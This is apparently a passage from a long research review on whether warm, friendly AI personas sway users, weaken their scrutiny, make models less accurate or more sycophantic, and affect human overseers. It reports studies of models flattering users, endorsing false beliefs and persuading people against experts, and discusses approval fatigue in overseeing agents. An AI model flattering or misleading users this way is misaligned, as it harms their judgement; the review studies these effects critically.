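Much of the advice people want concerns questions that, unlike quiz questions, have no right answer. A chatbot may argue that a city is overspending on flood defences, or that a cautious investor should avoid a certain stock, and the user has to decide how far to agree. Persuasion is a change in someone's attitude after they receive a message. It can happen without reliance. For example, a voter may lose some confidence in a plan and still support it.

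### An assistant that argues against experts

Yazan and colleagues measured both persuasion and reliance in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people in the UK about Harborview, an invented city that wants an automatic flood-barrier system. In the scenario, experts recommend setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then asked an AI assistant about the project and answered both questions again.

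The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prewritten arguments with everyone and never recommended a decision, but it ended each answer by encouraging people to reconsider the budget. Half of the participants talked to a warm version, which praised their questions and used emojis. Half of the people with each version also had the arguments explained through their own work, studies or hobbies. A nurse, for example, might have read a comparison between flood sensors and patient monitors.

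The researchers measured persuasion as confidence in the experts before the conversation minus confidence afterwards. They measured reliance by whether people changed their decision.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving the budget to rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal references | 11.5 points | 41 of 102 (40%) |
| Neutral, with personal references | 4.4 points | 39 of 103 (38%) |
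| Warm, no personal references | 4.0 points | 42 of 102 (41%) |
| Warm, with personal references | 8.2 points | 44 of 100 (44%) |

The assistant with neither warmth nor personal references shifted confidence the most. In the main statistical model, adding only warmth reduced the shift by 7.2 points, and adding only personal references reduced it by 7.1. Combining them offset most of these reductions, and the assistant with both was not detectably less persuasive than the one with neither.

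The effect of warmth therefore depended on the personal references. With those references, the warm assistant shifted confidence about 4 points more than the neutral one, although the margin of error is 6.6 points. Averaged over all participants, warmth reduced the shift by 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = .43).

### What the experiment could detect

The experiment had an 80% chance, a common standard for sensitivity, of detecting an effect of warmth as small as 0.20 standardised units, or about 9.5 points on the confidence scale. For the interaction between warmth and personal references, the smallest effect it could detect by that standard was about 13 points. Yazan and colleagues found smaller effects, at 7.2 points for warmth and 11.3 for the interaction.

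If warmth really cuts the shift by 7.2 points, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about 58% of the time. Significant results from such experiments also tend to be exaggerated, because smaller estimates would not have been statistically significant. The true effect may well be smaller than 7 points.

Warm answers were also easier to read. After adjustment for readability, warmth alone no longer had a significant effect (*p* = .26), though its interaction with personal references did (*p* = .03). This adjustment can't show whether warmth or readability mattered, because the warm wording made the answers easier to read.

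The result for decisions is even less precise. Among people who first approved the budget, 57% switched to rejecting it whether the assistants were warm (86 of 151) or neutral (80 of 140). The margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points, so warmth could have changed a fair number of decisions in either direction without the researchers noticing.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. Only 11 of the 116 people who first rejected the budget moved towards the experts. But the assistant always spoke last, and no group heard a person make the same arguments, so participants may have been deferring to the last argument they heard rather than to AI in particular.

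Participants also had no personal stake in the decision, since none of them lived in Harborview and no outcome could show that they had chosen badly. This was true in all four conditions, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but the 57% figure is a poor guide to how often people would overrule experts on their own flood insurance.

### Why the warm assistant may have done worse

Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, or that praise revealed an intent to persuade, but they tested neither explanation. They did not ask people whether the assistant seemed manipulative, and their "competent trust" scale measures whether it seemed honest, unbiased and principled, not whether it seemed capable. Warmth had no detectable effect on scores on this scale or on how comfortable people felt relying on the assistant.

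They also suggest that personal references suit a warm assistant but seem out of place coming from a neutral one. This could explain why the references made the neutral assistant less persuasive, but not why warmth made the one without them less persuasive. People rated the two warm versions almost equally warm (5.37 and 5.46 out of 7), yet lost 4.0 points of confidence after talking to one and 8.2 after the other. That difference in lost confidence could be due to chance (*p* = .22), but if it is real, something other than perceived warmth produced it.

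### Personas for financial advice

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result. University participants each impersonated an investor described in a short story, such as one who wants steady dividends from established companies. A chatbot interviewed each participant about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks. The participant ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared this ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores.

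In the part of the study on personas, 31 participants gave valid data. Each used an extroverted adviser and a conscientious one. The measure of success was Spearman's correlation, which for four stocks without ties is

*ρ* = 1 − (Σ*d*²)/10

where *d* is the difference between the participant's rank and the expert's rank for each stock. A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite ones, and random rankings average 0. Participants averaged 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. They were nonetheless more willing to use the extroverted adviser in future (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7, *p* = .005).

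Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in rankings. Random rankings of four stocks have a standard deviation of 0.58. If participants' rankings varied about as much, the difference between two averages of 31 rankings each would have a margin of error of about 0.29, twice the observed gap. The preference for the extroverted adviser is therefore much better supported than the claim that this adviser led people to worse choices.

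The evidence that people trusted it more is also limited. Among all participants, the two advisers scored about the same for emotional trust, meaning how content people felt relying on them (5.15 and 5.04). The difference was significant only among those for whom both advisers had correctly identified at least half of the investor's preferences (5.24 against 4.71, *p* = .034).

Extraversion is not the same as warmth, and these personas also differed in other ways. The extroverted adviser was also high in agreeableness, which is closer to warmth, and in openness, but low in conscientiousness. It used more positive language and passed over serious drawbacks of the stocks, while the conscientious adviser gave a more balanced view. Some participants found the conscientious adviser less confident. Any of these differences could have influenced their rankings, so the experiment can't show the effect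 of a friendly manner when the advice stays the same.

### Feeling safer without accepting more

Confidence ratings and decisions may not capture every way customers respond to warmth. *Rethinking conversation styles of chatbots from the customer perspective* (Xiao, Yazan and Situmeang, 2025) reports an online-shopping experiment with 320 participants. Each participant encountered a chatbot that was either warm or cold and either competent or incompetent.

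Only warmth lowered the risk customers perceived, while only competence made them more accepting of the chatbot. Both made customers feel closer to it. This experiment included cold chatbots, so warmth's lack of effect on acceptance can't be due only to comparing a friendly assistant with a slightly friendlier one.

Lower perceived risk could still reduce scrutiny. A customer who thinks little can go wrong has less reason to read the returns policy or compare prices, even if they are no keener on the chatbot. To test this, researchers would have to record what customers check before they buy.

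### Large studies of political persuasion

Far larger experiments have compared persuasion strategies for chatbots, though none isolates a warm tone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with language models and randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the other person's views and experiences before arguing, was less persuasive than the simple instruction.

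This evidence is about listening rather than friendliness, and listening may have led the models to state fewer facts. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 18,978 conversations. Their AI systems beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points, which left it no more persuasive than the debaters.

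The limit also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, and their feeling of being understood by 7. Information seems to have mattered more than rapport, though the drop in rapport may have contributed. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. However, the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories with people who were harder to convince.

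Persuasion through facts isn't necessarily safer than persuasion through charm, because participants could hardly tell when claims were false. Participants' suspicion that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, motivational interviewing, a gentler approach in which a counsellor helps people explore their own reasons for change, had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The other three approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

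Experiments on conspiracy beliefs come closer to testing tone. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 under eight sets of instructions. The model still reduced belief when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, but it had no effect when it tried to persuade without counterevidence. According to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), David Rand, one of the researchers behind the original debunking chatbot, said it worked just as well when told to drop politeness and rapport building. On this evidence, warmth isn't necessary for persuasion and can't replace an argument, though it could still make a good argument more persuasive.

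### When attitudes and actions diverge

In the flood experiment, participants' confidence varied with the assistant's style, but their decisions did not detectably change. Other researchers have found similar gaps between what people think and what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), giving people information about the issue changed their attitudes most but was the least effective of eight strategies at getting them to sign a petition, though it still raised signing by 16 percentage points.

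In a study of charitable giving, *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk to one of eight chatbots that differed in optimism, authority and emotional reasoning. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to donate more. A pessimistic chatbot isn't necessarily cold, though, and the chatbots' overall personalities had no significant effect on donations. Even so, a designer who judged these chatbots by how much people trusted them could have picked one that raised less money.

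### Conditions that might explain the conflict

In *The Decision to Verify*, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would accept a wrong answer. In the flood experiment, warmth made the plain assistant less persuasive and had no detectable effect on decisions. Chance may explain part of this contrast, since the increase in acceptance and the drop in persuasiveness both only just reached significance. Differences between the tasks could also contribute.

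Yazan and colleagues think warmth sways people mainly when they are unsure, and that uncertainty mattered little in Harborview because a wrong decision had no consequences. But the participants knew almost nothing about the city, so they can hardly have been sure of the facts. A better explanation may be that a friendly tone counts for more when no other source stands out. Harborview participants had read a clear assessment from named experts before the assistant said anything, whereas people in the search task often found websites that contradicted one another.

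Stakes are a less likely explanation, because they were low in both experiments. If people lean on likable sources when they have little reason to think hard, as Chaiken's theory holds, the flood task should have favoured the warm assistant. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people who wanted to be accurate found cold, competent sources more persuasive than warm, incompetent ones. Participants may have wanted to judge a flood budget accurately even without a reward. Researchers could test this by paying some participants much more than others for a well-judged answer.

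Formality is a more promising explanation. "Amazing question!" suits a trivia quiz better than a discussion of flood risk. Yazan and colleagues cite evidence that smiling emoticons in formal settings make a writer seem less competent without making them seem warmer. The emoji-using assistants could also have seemed less competent, but participants did find them warmer.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 Americans the same financial advice in a neutral AI style, a professional style and the chatty style of an online forum. People found the chatty version easier to read than the neutral one but thought its source less knowledgeable, and they were no more willing to trust or follow it. They were most willing to follow the professional version. The study measured stated intentions about somebody else's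 finances, and the styles differed in reasoning as well as tone. Informality isn't always a handicap on serious subjects. The Indian health workers in Wadhwa and colleagues' study said they would follow nearly all of the friendly colleague's wrong advice.

Finally, emojis and praise are different from attentiveness. To respond to someone's situation, an assistant has to take in what they said, but it can call every question great without doing so. The warm flood assistant was more persuasive when it also referred to people's backgrounds, but the difference was not statistically significant, and mentioning someone's hobby is a shallow kind of attention. A proper test of attentiveness would give every assistant the same arguments, then have some respond closely to the user's concerns while others only added emojis.

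People may be poor judges of attentiveness. In another part of the financial study, 29 participants compared an adviser that used what it had learned about the investor's preferences with one that did not. Their rankings correlated better with the expert's when they used the first adviser (0.31 against 0.11). When that adviser had misunderstood most of the preferences, the correlation was −0.23, worse than random ranking would give on average. Yet participants rated the two advisers almost equally on understanding their needs, at 5.72 and 5.76 out of 7.

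## Whether warm models make more mistakes

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues kept the chatbot's claims the same and changed only its tone. But training a model to be warm may change its answers as well as its tone. If warm models make more mistakes, any loss of scrutiny does more harm, because users who accept errors more readily also encounter more of them.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to be warmer and found that the models then gave more wrong answers on average. Critics have since argued that the training data, not the warmth, causes most of the accuracy loss in such training.

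### Five models trained to sound like a close friend

The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies. They drew equally on six kinds of exchange, including factual questions, coding, creative writing and refusals, so that the models would not learn to be warm about only one kind of request. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions. GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate the user's feelings and use "we" to build a connection, while preserving every factual detail. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that the facts had not changed.

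They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the warm replies. The models ranged from Llama-8b, with 8 billion parameters, to OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Each original model and its warm version answered 500 questions on each of three topics (trivia, common misconceptions and medicine) and 125 on conspiracy theories. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched one human grader's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

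The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 in trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the estimated average rise was 7.43 points. The original models answered 4% to 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the task.

Some of the mistakes sound like friendly attempts to avoid an argument. Coughing does not stop a heart attack, but in an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a warm model wrote that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Other mistakes are confused. The warm GPT-4o named World War II as the deadliest war that the United States stayed out of, then added that the country played a significant role in it.

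Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write in the university's press release that warm chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate". That figure is for the worst conditions, and the losses varied greatly between models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost through warmth training, as reported in the earlier version of the paper.

| Model | Plain question | User says they are sad | User states a false belief | Both |
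|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

### Sad users and mistaken users

To imitate users who confide in a chatbot, the researchers added sentences such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" to the questions. When users expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When users expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no detectable difference.

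Sadness is a serious risk for some warm models but doesn't seem to harm all of them, a difference the average doesn't show. It greatly increased the accuracy losses of both Llama models and Qwen-32b, but GPT-4o and Mistral-Small lost less accuracy on sad questions than on plain ones. GPT-4o was also the most accurate of the five.

In other versions of the questions, the user stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Warm models then had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models. The gap was about 7 points when users stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points come from increased sycophancy, meaning extra agreement with the user.

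### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its new style, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the warm models standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The fine-tuning seems to have harmed open-ended factual answers more than general ability.

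Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warmth from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most important control was training models to be cold. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be direct and unemotional, then fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the condition. If fine-tuning on these conversations were itself harmful, the cold models should have got worse too.

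Finally, the researchers instructed three models to be warm instead of training them to be. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it had with training. When users stated false beliefs, it fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. But on plain questions, the warm instruction raised Llama-70b's accuracy from 78.1% to 82.5%.

The study has limits that these controls don't address. All five models date from 2024, and commercial assistants go through more elaborate training, which may balance warmth against accuracy better. The emotional sentences were unrelated to the questions that followed, whereas a real user who mentions being sad usually wants to talk about it. The researchers also left refusals out of the comparison on three of the four tasks. The two original Llama models refused more than 600 medical prompts each, while their warm versions refused 50 and 56.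 The warm versions therefore attempted some questions that the originals had refused, and these may have been harder.

### The case against the training data

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that isolating the effect of warmth requires both a cold control and a model trained on the same conversations with the original replies. They rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on either the original or the warm replies.

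They tested the models on many tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues had also used three of them (trivia, misconceptions and medicine). The table shows the average change in accuracy on those three, in percentage points.

| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9.0 | −5.3 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 |

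Training on the unaltered replies reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, a mismatch between the long, rambling chats used for training and the short factual questions used for testing.

This is a strong objection, but it doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models kept their accuracy after training on the same kind of conversation. The larger models in that experiment may have withstood the training better, especially since it used about a tenth as many conversations. If so, warmth did make their warm versions less accurate. Alternatively, a cold style may improve factual answers, which would have hidden the damage from training. Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78% to 85% after cold training, which suggests that the cold replies were not a neutral comparison. Training Qwen-32b, Llama-70b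 and GPT-4o on the unaltered replies would show which explanation is right.

The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about medicine and misconceptions, which leave a model little room to soften an answer. On their open-ended trivia questions, Llama and Qwen each lost 4 points more after warm training than after training on the original replies, while DeepSeek lost 9 points less.

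In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, all with warm replies. Accuracy on the three factual tasks fell by only about half a point on average. A developer can apparently make a small model warmer without making it worse at facts, provided the training includes practice at the relevant tasks. But scores on a separate test, which measured whether a model's statements under pressure match the beliefs it expresses otherwise, fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. The cause is again uncertain, because the test had only 125 items and the experiment had no comparison version with unaltered replies. Still, these drops are what one would expect if warmth leads a model to avoid disagreement.

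The larger effect of sadness did not clearly reappear either. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions and gave them to Llama and DeepSeek. On the same three tasks, accuracy fell by an average of about 2 points for the warm versions and about 1 point for the original versions. The worst result came from the original Llama, whose accuracy on a medical reasoning test fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services instead of answering their question.

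Their results for prompting were as inconsistent as those of Ibrahim and colleagues. An instruction to be warm cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. The same instruction halved Llama's score in medical reasoning but raised its score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long prompt led it to work through the problem. Anyone who prompts a model to adopt a friendly persona would have to test that model on the tasks it will perform.

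### How the two effects could combine

A rough calculation shows what would happen if warmth affected both the model and its users. Suppose that a neutral model gets 20% of its answers wrong and that its users accept half of these. If *e* is the model's error rate and *F* is the rate at which users accept wrong answers, then

wrong answers accepted per 100 = 100 × *e* × *F*

For the neutral model, this gives 100 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 10. For the warm model, adding the 7.4 points from Ibrahim and colleagues raises *e* to 27.4%, and applying the odds ratio of 2.05 from *The Decision to Verify* raises *F* to 67%. The result is 100 × 0.274 × 0.67, or about 18.

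The error rate comes from fine-tuned models answering test questions, while the odds ratio comes from people using a different model that made mistakes the researchers had planned. The odds ratio's 95% range alone would allow answers from 14 to 22. If the critics are right that suitable training avoids the loss of accuracy, the answer is about 13.

People also seemed to accept more right answers from the warm chatbot, so the table uses the increase from 90% to 95% in the earlier invented example. It also uses that example's assumption that users who reject a wrong answer find the right one.

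| Change | Wrong answers accepted per 100 | Questions users get right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 82% |
| Users accept more, model equally accurate | 13 | 82% |
| Model less accurate, users accept as before | 14 | 79% |
| Both | 18 | 78% |

On these assumptions, users' greater readiness to accept answers does almost no net harm, but they get about three fewer right answers per 100 because the model is less accurate. The effect of warm training on a model's accuracy may therefore matter more than the effect of a warm tone on how careful people are, at least when accepting a wrong answer is no worse than rejecting a right one.

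### Whether a warm character has to be agreeable

Developers could avoid part of the problem if they could make a model friendly without making it more inclined to agree. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested how closely friendliness is linked to the tendency to agree. They had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each character received 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. The researchers measured agreeableness by having the model rate how well 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy described the character.

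In 9 of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this link is true almost by definition, because the cooperation items measure a preference for avoiding conflict. But in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the correlation was negative (−0.48).

Models were usually less sycophantic when playing a character than by default. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with users 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant but only 5% of the time, on average, in character. Even most of the kindly mediators it played agreed less than the ordinary assistant did. The messages concerned opinions, so the study didn't test whether the characters would endorse false statements. The researchers also scored agreement by matching keywords, which can misclassify an answer given in character.

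Other researchers have looked for the link inside the models. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats warmth and compliance with harmful requests as two directions in a model's internal activity. If θ is the angle between them, then moving a distance *s* towards warmth also moves the model a distance

*s* × cos θ

towards compliance. When cos θ is close to 1, a warmer model is almost automatically a more compliant one, and when it is close to 0, the two are independent. The overlap was high in Llama-3.1-8B but already low in Mistral and Qwen before any fine-tuning. A shared direction could therefore explain why warmth training weakens the safety of some models, but it explains much less in others. Ibrahim and colleagues, for their part, found no such weakening.

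Agreement with users also seems to have its own mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. These heads pick up the user's stated opinion early and bias the model's search for an answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. Researchers could disable the same heads in a model trained to be warm. If it stopped endorsing false beliefs but readers found it just as friendly, that would be good evidence that warmth doesn't depend on agreement.

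Training can reduce sycophancy in current commercial models too. Anthropic reports that after it added training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in such conversations. The improvement extended to other subjects. To learn whether the training also reduced warmth, one would have to measure warmth and sycophancy in the same model.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

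Sycophancy is hardest for users to detect in personal advice, because there is often no fact to look up. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but eleven leading models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes one person who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

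Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to see how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with the sycophantic AI, on scales from 1 to 7.

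| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, as expected for people who already had a settled view of it, but a full point is still a lot for one short conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those given disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

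People nonetheless preferred the advice that misled them. They trusted the sycophantic AI's ability and integrity 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to consult it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce its influence on their judgement.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The differences therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and some participants may have become less sure of themselves because a chatbot criticized them.

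In the experiment most relevant to warmth, half of the participants read replies in a warm, humanlike style and the rest read replies in a neutral, machine-like style. What a reply said about a participant's behaviour mattered far more than its tone. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, and it did not change the effect of sycophancy on either. Judging from the precision of the other estimates, the experiment would probably have detected a tone effect of half a point, which is a quarter of the effect that sycophancy had on people's belief that they were right.

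Tone did alter one result. Sycophancy raised trust in the AI's integrity by about 0.6 points when the style was neutral, but apparently by almost nothing when it was warm. The difference was barely statistically significant. It would fit the idea that people become suspicious when an adviser is friendly and agrees with them completely.

### When friendliness gives flattery away

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) tested that idea with 224 Americans, who discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot opened with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either adopted that opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either praised the participant, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or stayed neutral and professional.

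Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Manner | Adopts the user's opinion | Keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less sincere and the neutral one more sincere. In follow-up comments, some people who had talked to the complimentary chatbot that agreed with them compared it to a "yes man". One man who had talked to the neutral chatbot that agreed with him thought it did so because he was making good points, not because of its programming, although it was following instructions to side with him.

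Sun and Wang conclude that agreement lowers trust in a complimentary chatbot and raises trust in a neutral one, but their evidence is less direct than this suggests. The two differences in rated authenticity each have a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points, so the finding rests on the contrast between them (*p* = .033). The effect on trust comes from a statistical model that assumes authenticity influences trust, but people may have rated the chatbot as more authentic because they already trusted it. The compliments also made the chatbot seem only slightly warmer and more encouraging (4.97 against 4.81), perhaps because even the neutral version was polite.

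Praise also had a separate, opposite effect by making the chatbot feel more like a social presence (4.10 against 3.56). Participants who felt this more strongly trusted the chatbot more. Praise may therefore raise trust as long as the chatbot will also disagree. Several participants said they liked having their view acknowledged before hearing the other side.

Hardly anyone changed their mind about self-driving cars. Among people who started with a clear opinion, the share who kept or strengthened it was 73% with the neutral, agreeing chatbot, 68% with the complimentary, agreeing one, and 57% to 60% with the two balanced ones. With about 56 people in each group, the gap between the two agreeing chatbots is two or three people. But if the pattern is real, removing the praise from a sycophantic model would make its agreement more convincing.

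People can also notice sycophancy when it contradicts something they know. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, some participants used a model that endorsed false claims to match their presumed beliefs. They chose to trust it only 58% of the time, and their trust fell during the task. Trust rose among those who used an ordinary model. Participants had facts to compare with the model's answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister usually has no such facts, and the chatbot has heard only one side.

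## Whether warmth affects people who supervise or switch off AI systems

Someone who oversees an AI system usually has more ways to check its work than someone who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel. A programmer who reviews an AI agent's code knows the language, can run the program, and may be blamed if it fails. If Chaiken's theory is right, that responsibility should lead her to think about the code and give less weight to how likeable the agent seems.

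*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also describes several handicaps that overseers have. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than people can read them. Frequent requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many agents ask their own users for approval, so the person who must decide whether to stop the job also wants it finished. A tired overseer with too much to read may judge the agent by its manner, as an uninterested user might. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether overseers respond to warmth as users do, which is the argument's fourth premise.

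### Machines with good manners

Engineers have studied the manners of automated systems for over two decades under the name of etiquette, which, like politeness in general, is not the same as caring. This work began in 2000 with Miller's complaint that adaptive software too often behaved like a small child, interrupting people's work to show off what it could do. Interruptions remained central to later research. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012), in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of a system that followed social conventions about when to interrupt.

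*Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2004) reports the best-known experiment, though its subject is "largely unpersonified machines" rather than personas. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, diagnosed aircraft engine faults with help from an automated adviser that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. The polite version was patient, while the rude version interrupted and hurried people. According to the summary in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021), people trusted the polite version more and performed better with it. They did nearly as well with the polite adviser at 60% reliability as with the rude one at 80%.

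Interruptions distract operators from the fault, so a system that interrupts less could improve their work even if they felt nothing towards it. They may also have trusted it more for the good reason that it was easier to work with. Performance rose along with trust, so the experiment gives no sign that politeness made people careless. But it was very small, and it did not test whether people behave differently towards a system that seems to care about them.

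### Praise and blame

Guyton's own experiment, at Clemson University, came closer to testing warmth because it varied praise and blame. It used data from 204 students, who each played either a taxi dispatcher or a battlefield commander. Dispatchers had ten seconds to find the taxi and customer closest to each other on a map. Commanders did the same with friendly and enemy units. An automated aid listed the possible pairs with their distances, either in random order or from best to worst. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

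After a correct choice, the polite version displayed messages such as "great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up". When the student was wrong, it displayed an apology. The rude version displayed curt acknowledgements for right answers and red messages such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare" for mistakes.

| Measure | Polite aid | Rude aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, taxi task | 64.3% | 68.9% |
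| Right answers, battlefield task | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Right answers when the aid sorted the pairs | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Reported reliance on the aid when it sorted the pairs (10 to 100) | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| Confidence in managing without the aid (10 to 100) | 66.7 | 62.8 |
| Workload (sum of six ratings) | 352 | 369 |

The students did better with the rude aid in the taxi task, and they relied on it more when it sorted the pairs. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* appears to be the published account of the same experiment. It reports that rudeness also increased automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. The extra reliance improved performance when the aid was most capable, sorting the pairs with 80% reliability.

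People deferred more to a system that blamed them, which is almost the opposite of the worry about warm personas. The criticism may have made them doubt their own ability and rely on the aid instead. Their own judgement added little, since a student who always chose the top pair on the sorted list would have scored about 70% across the two levels of reliability, only slightly less than either group did.

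Guyton considers other explanations, such as that the red messages made students more alert or that blame made the task seem more important. In the taxi task, students with the rude aid were also better at a second job, noticing when a particular name appeared on the screen (48% against 36%), but only 48 students did this job well enough for Guyton to analyse their results. Alertness alone would not explain the rise in automation bias, since more alert students should have caught more of the aid's mistakes.

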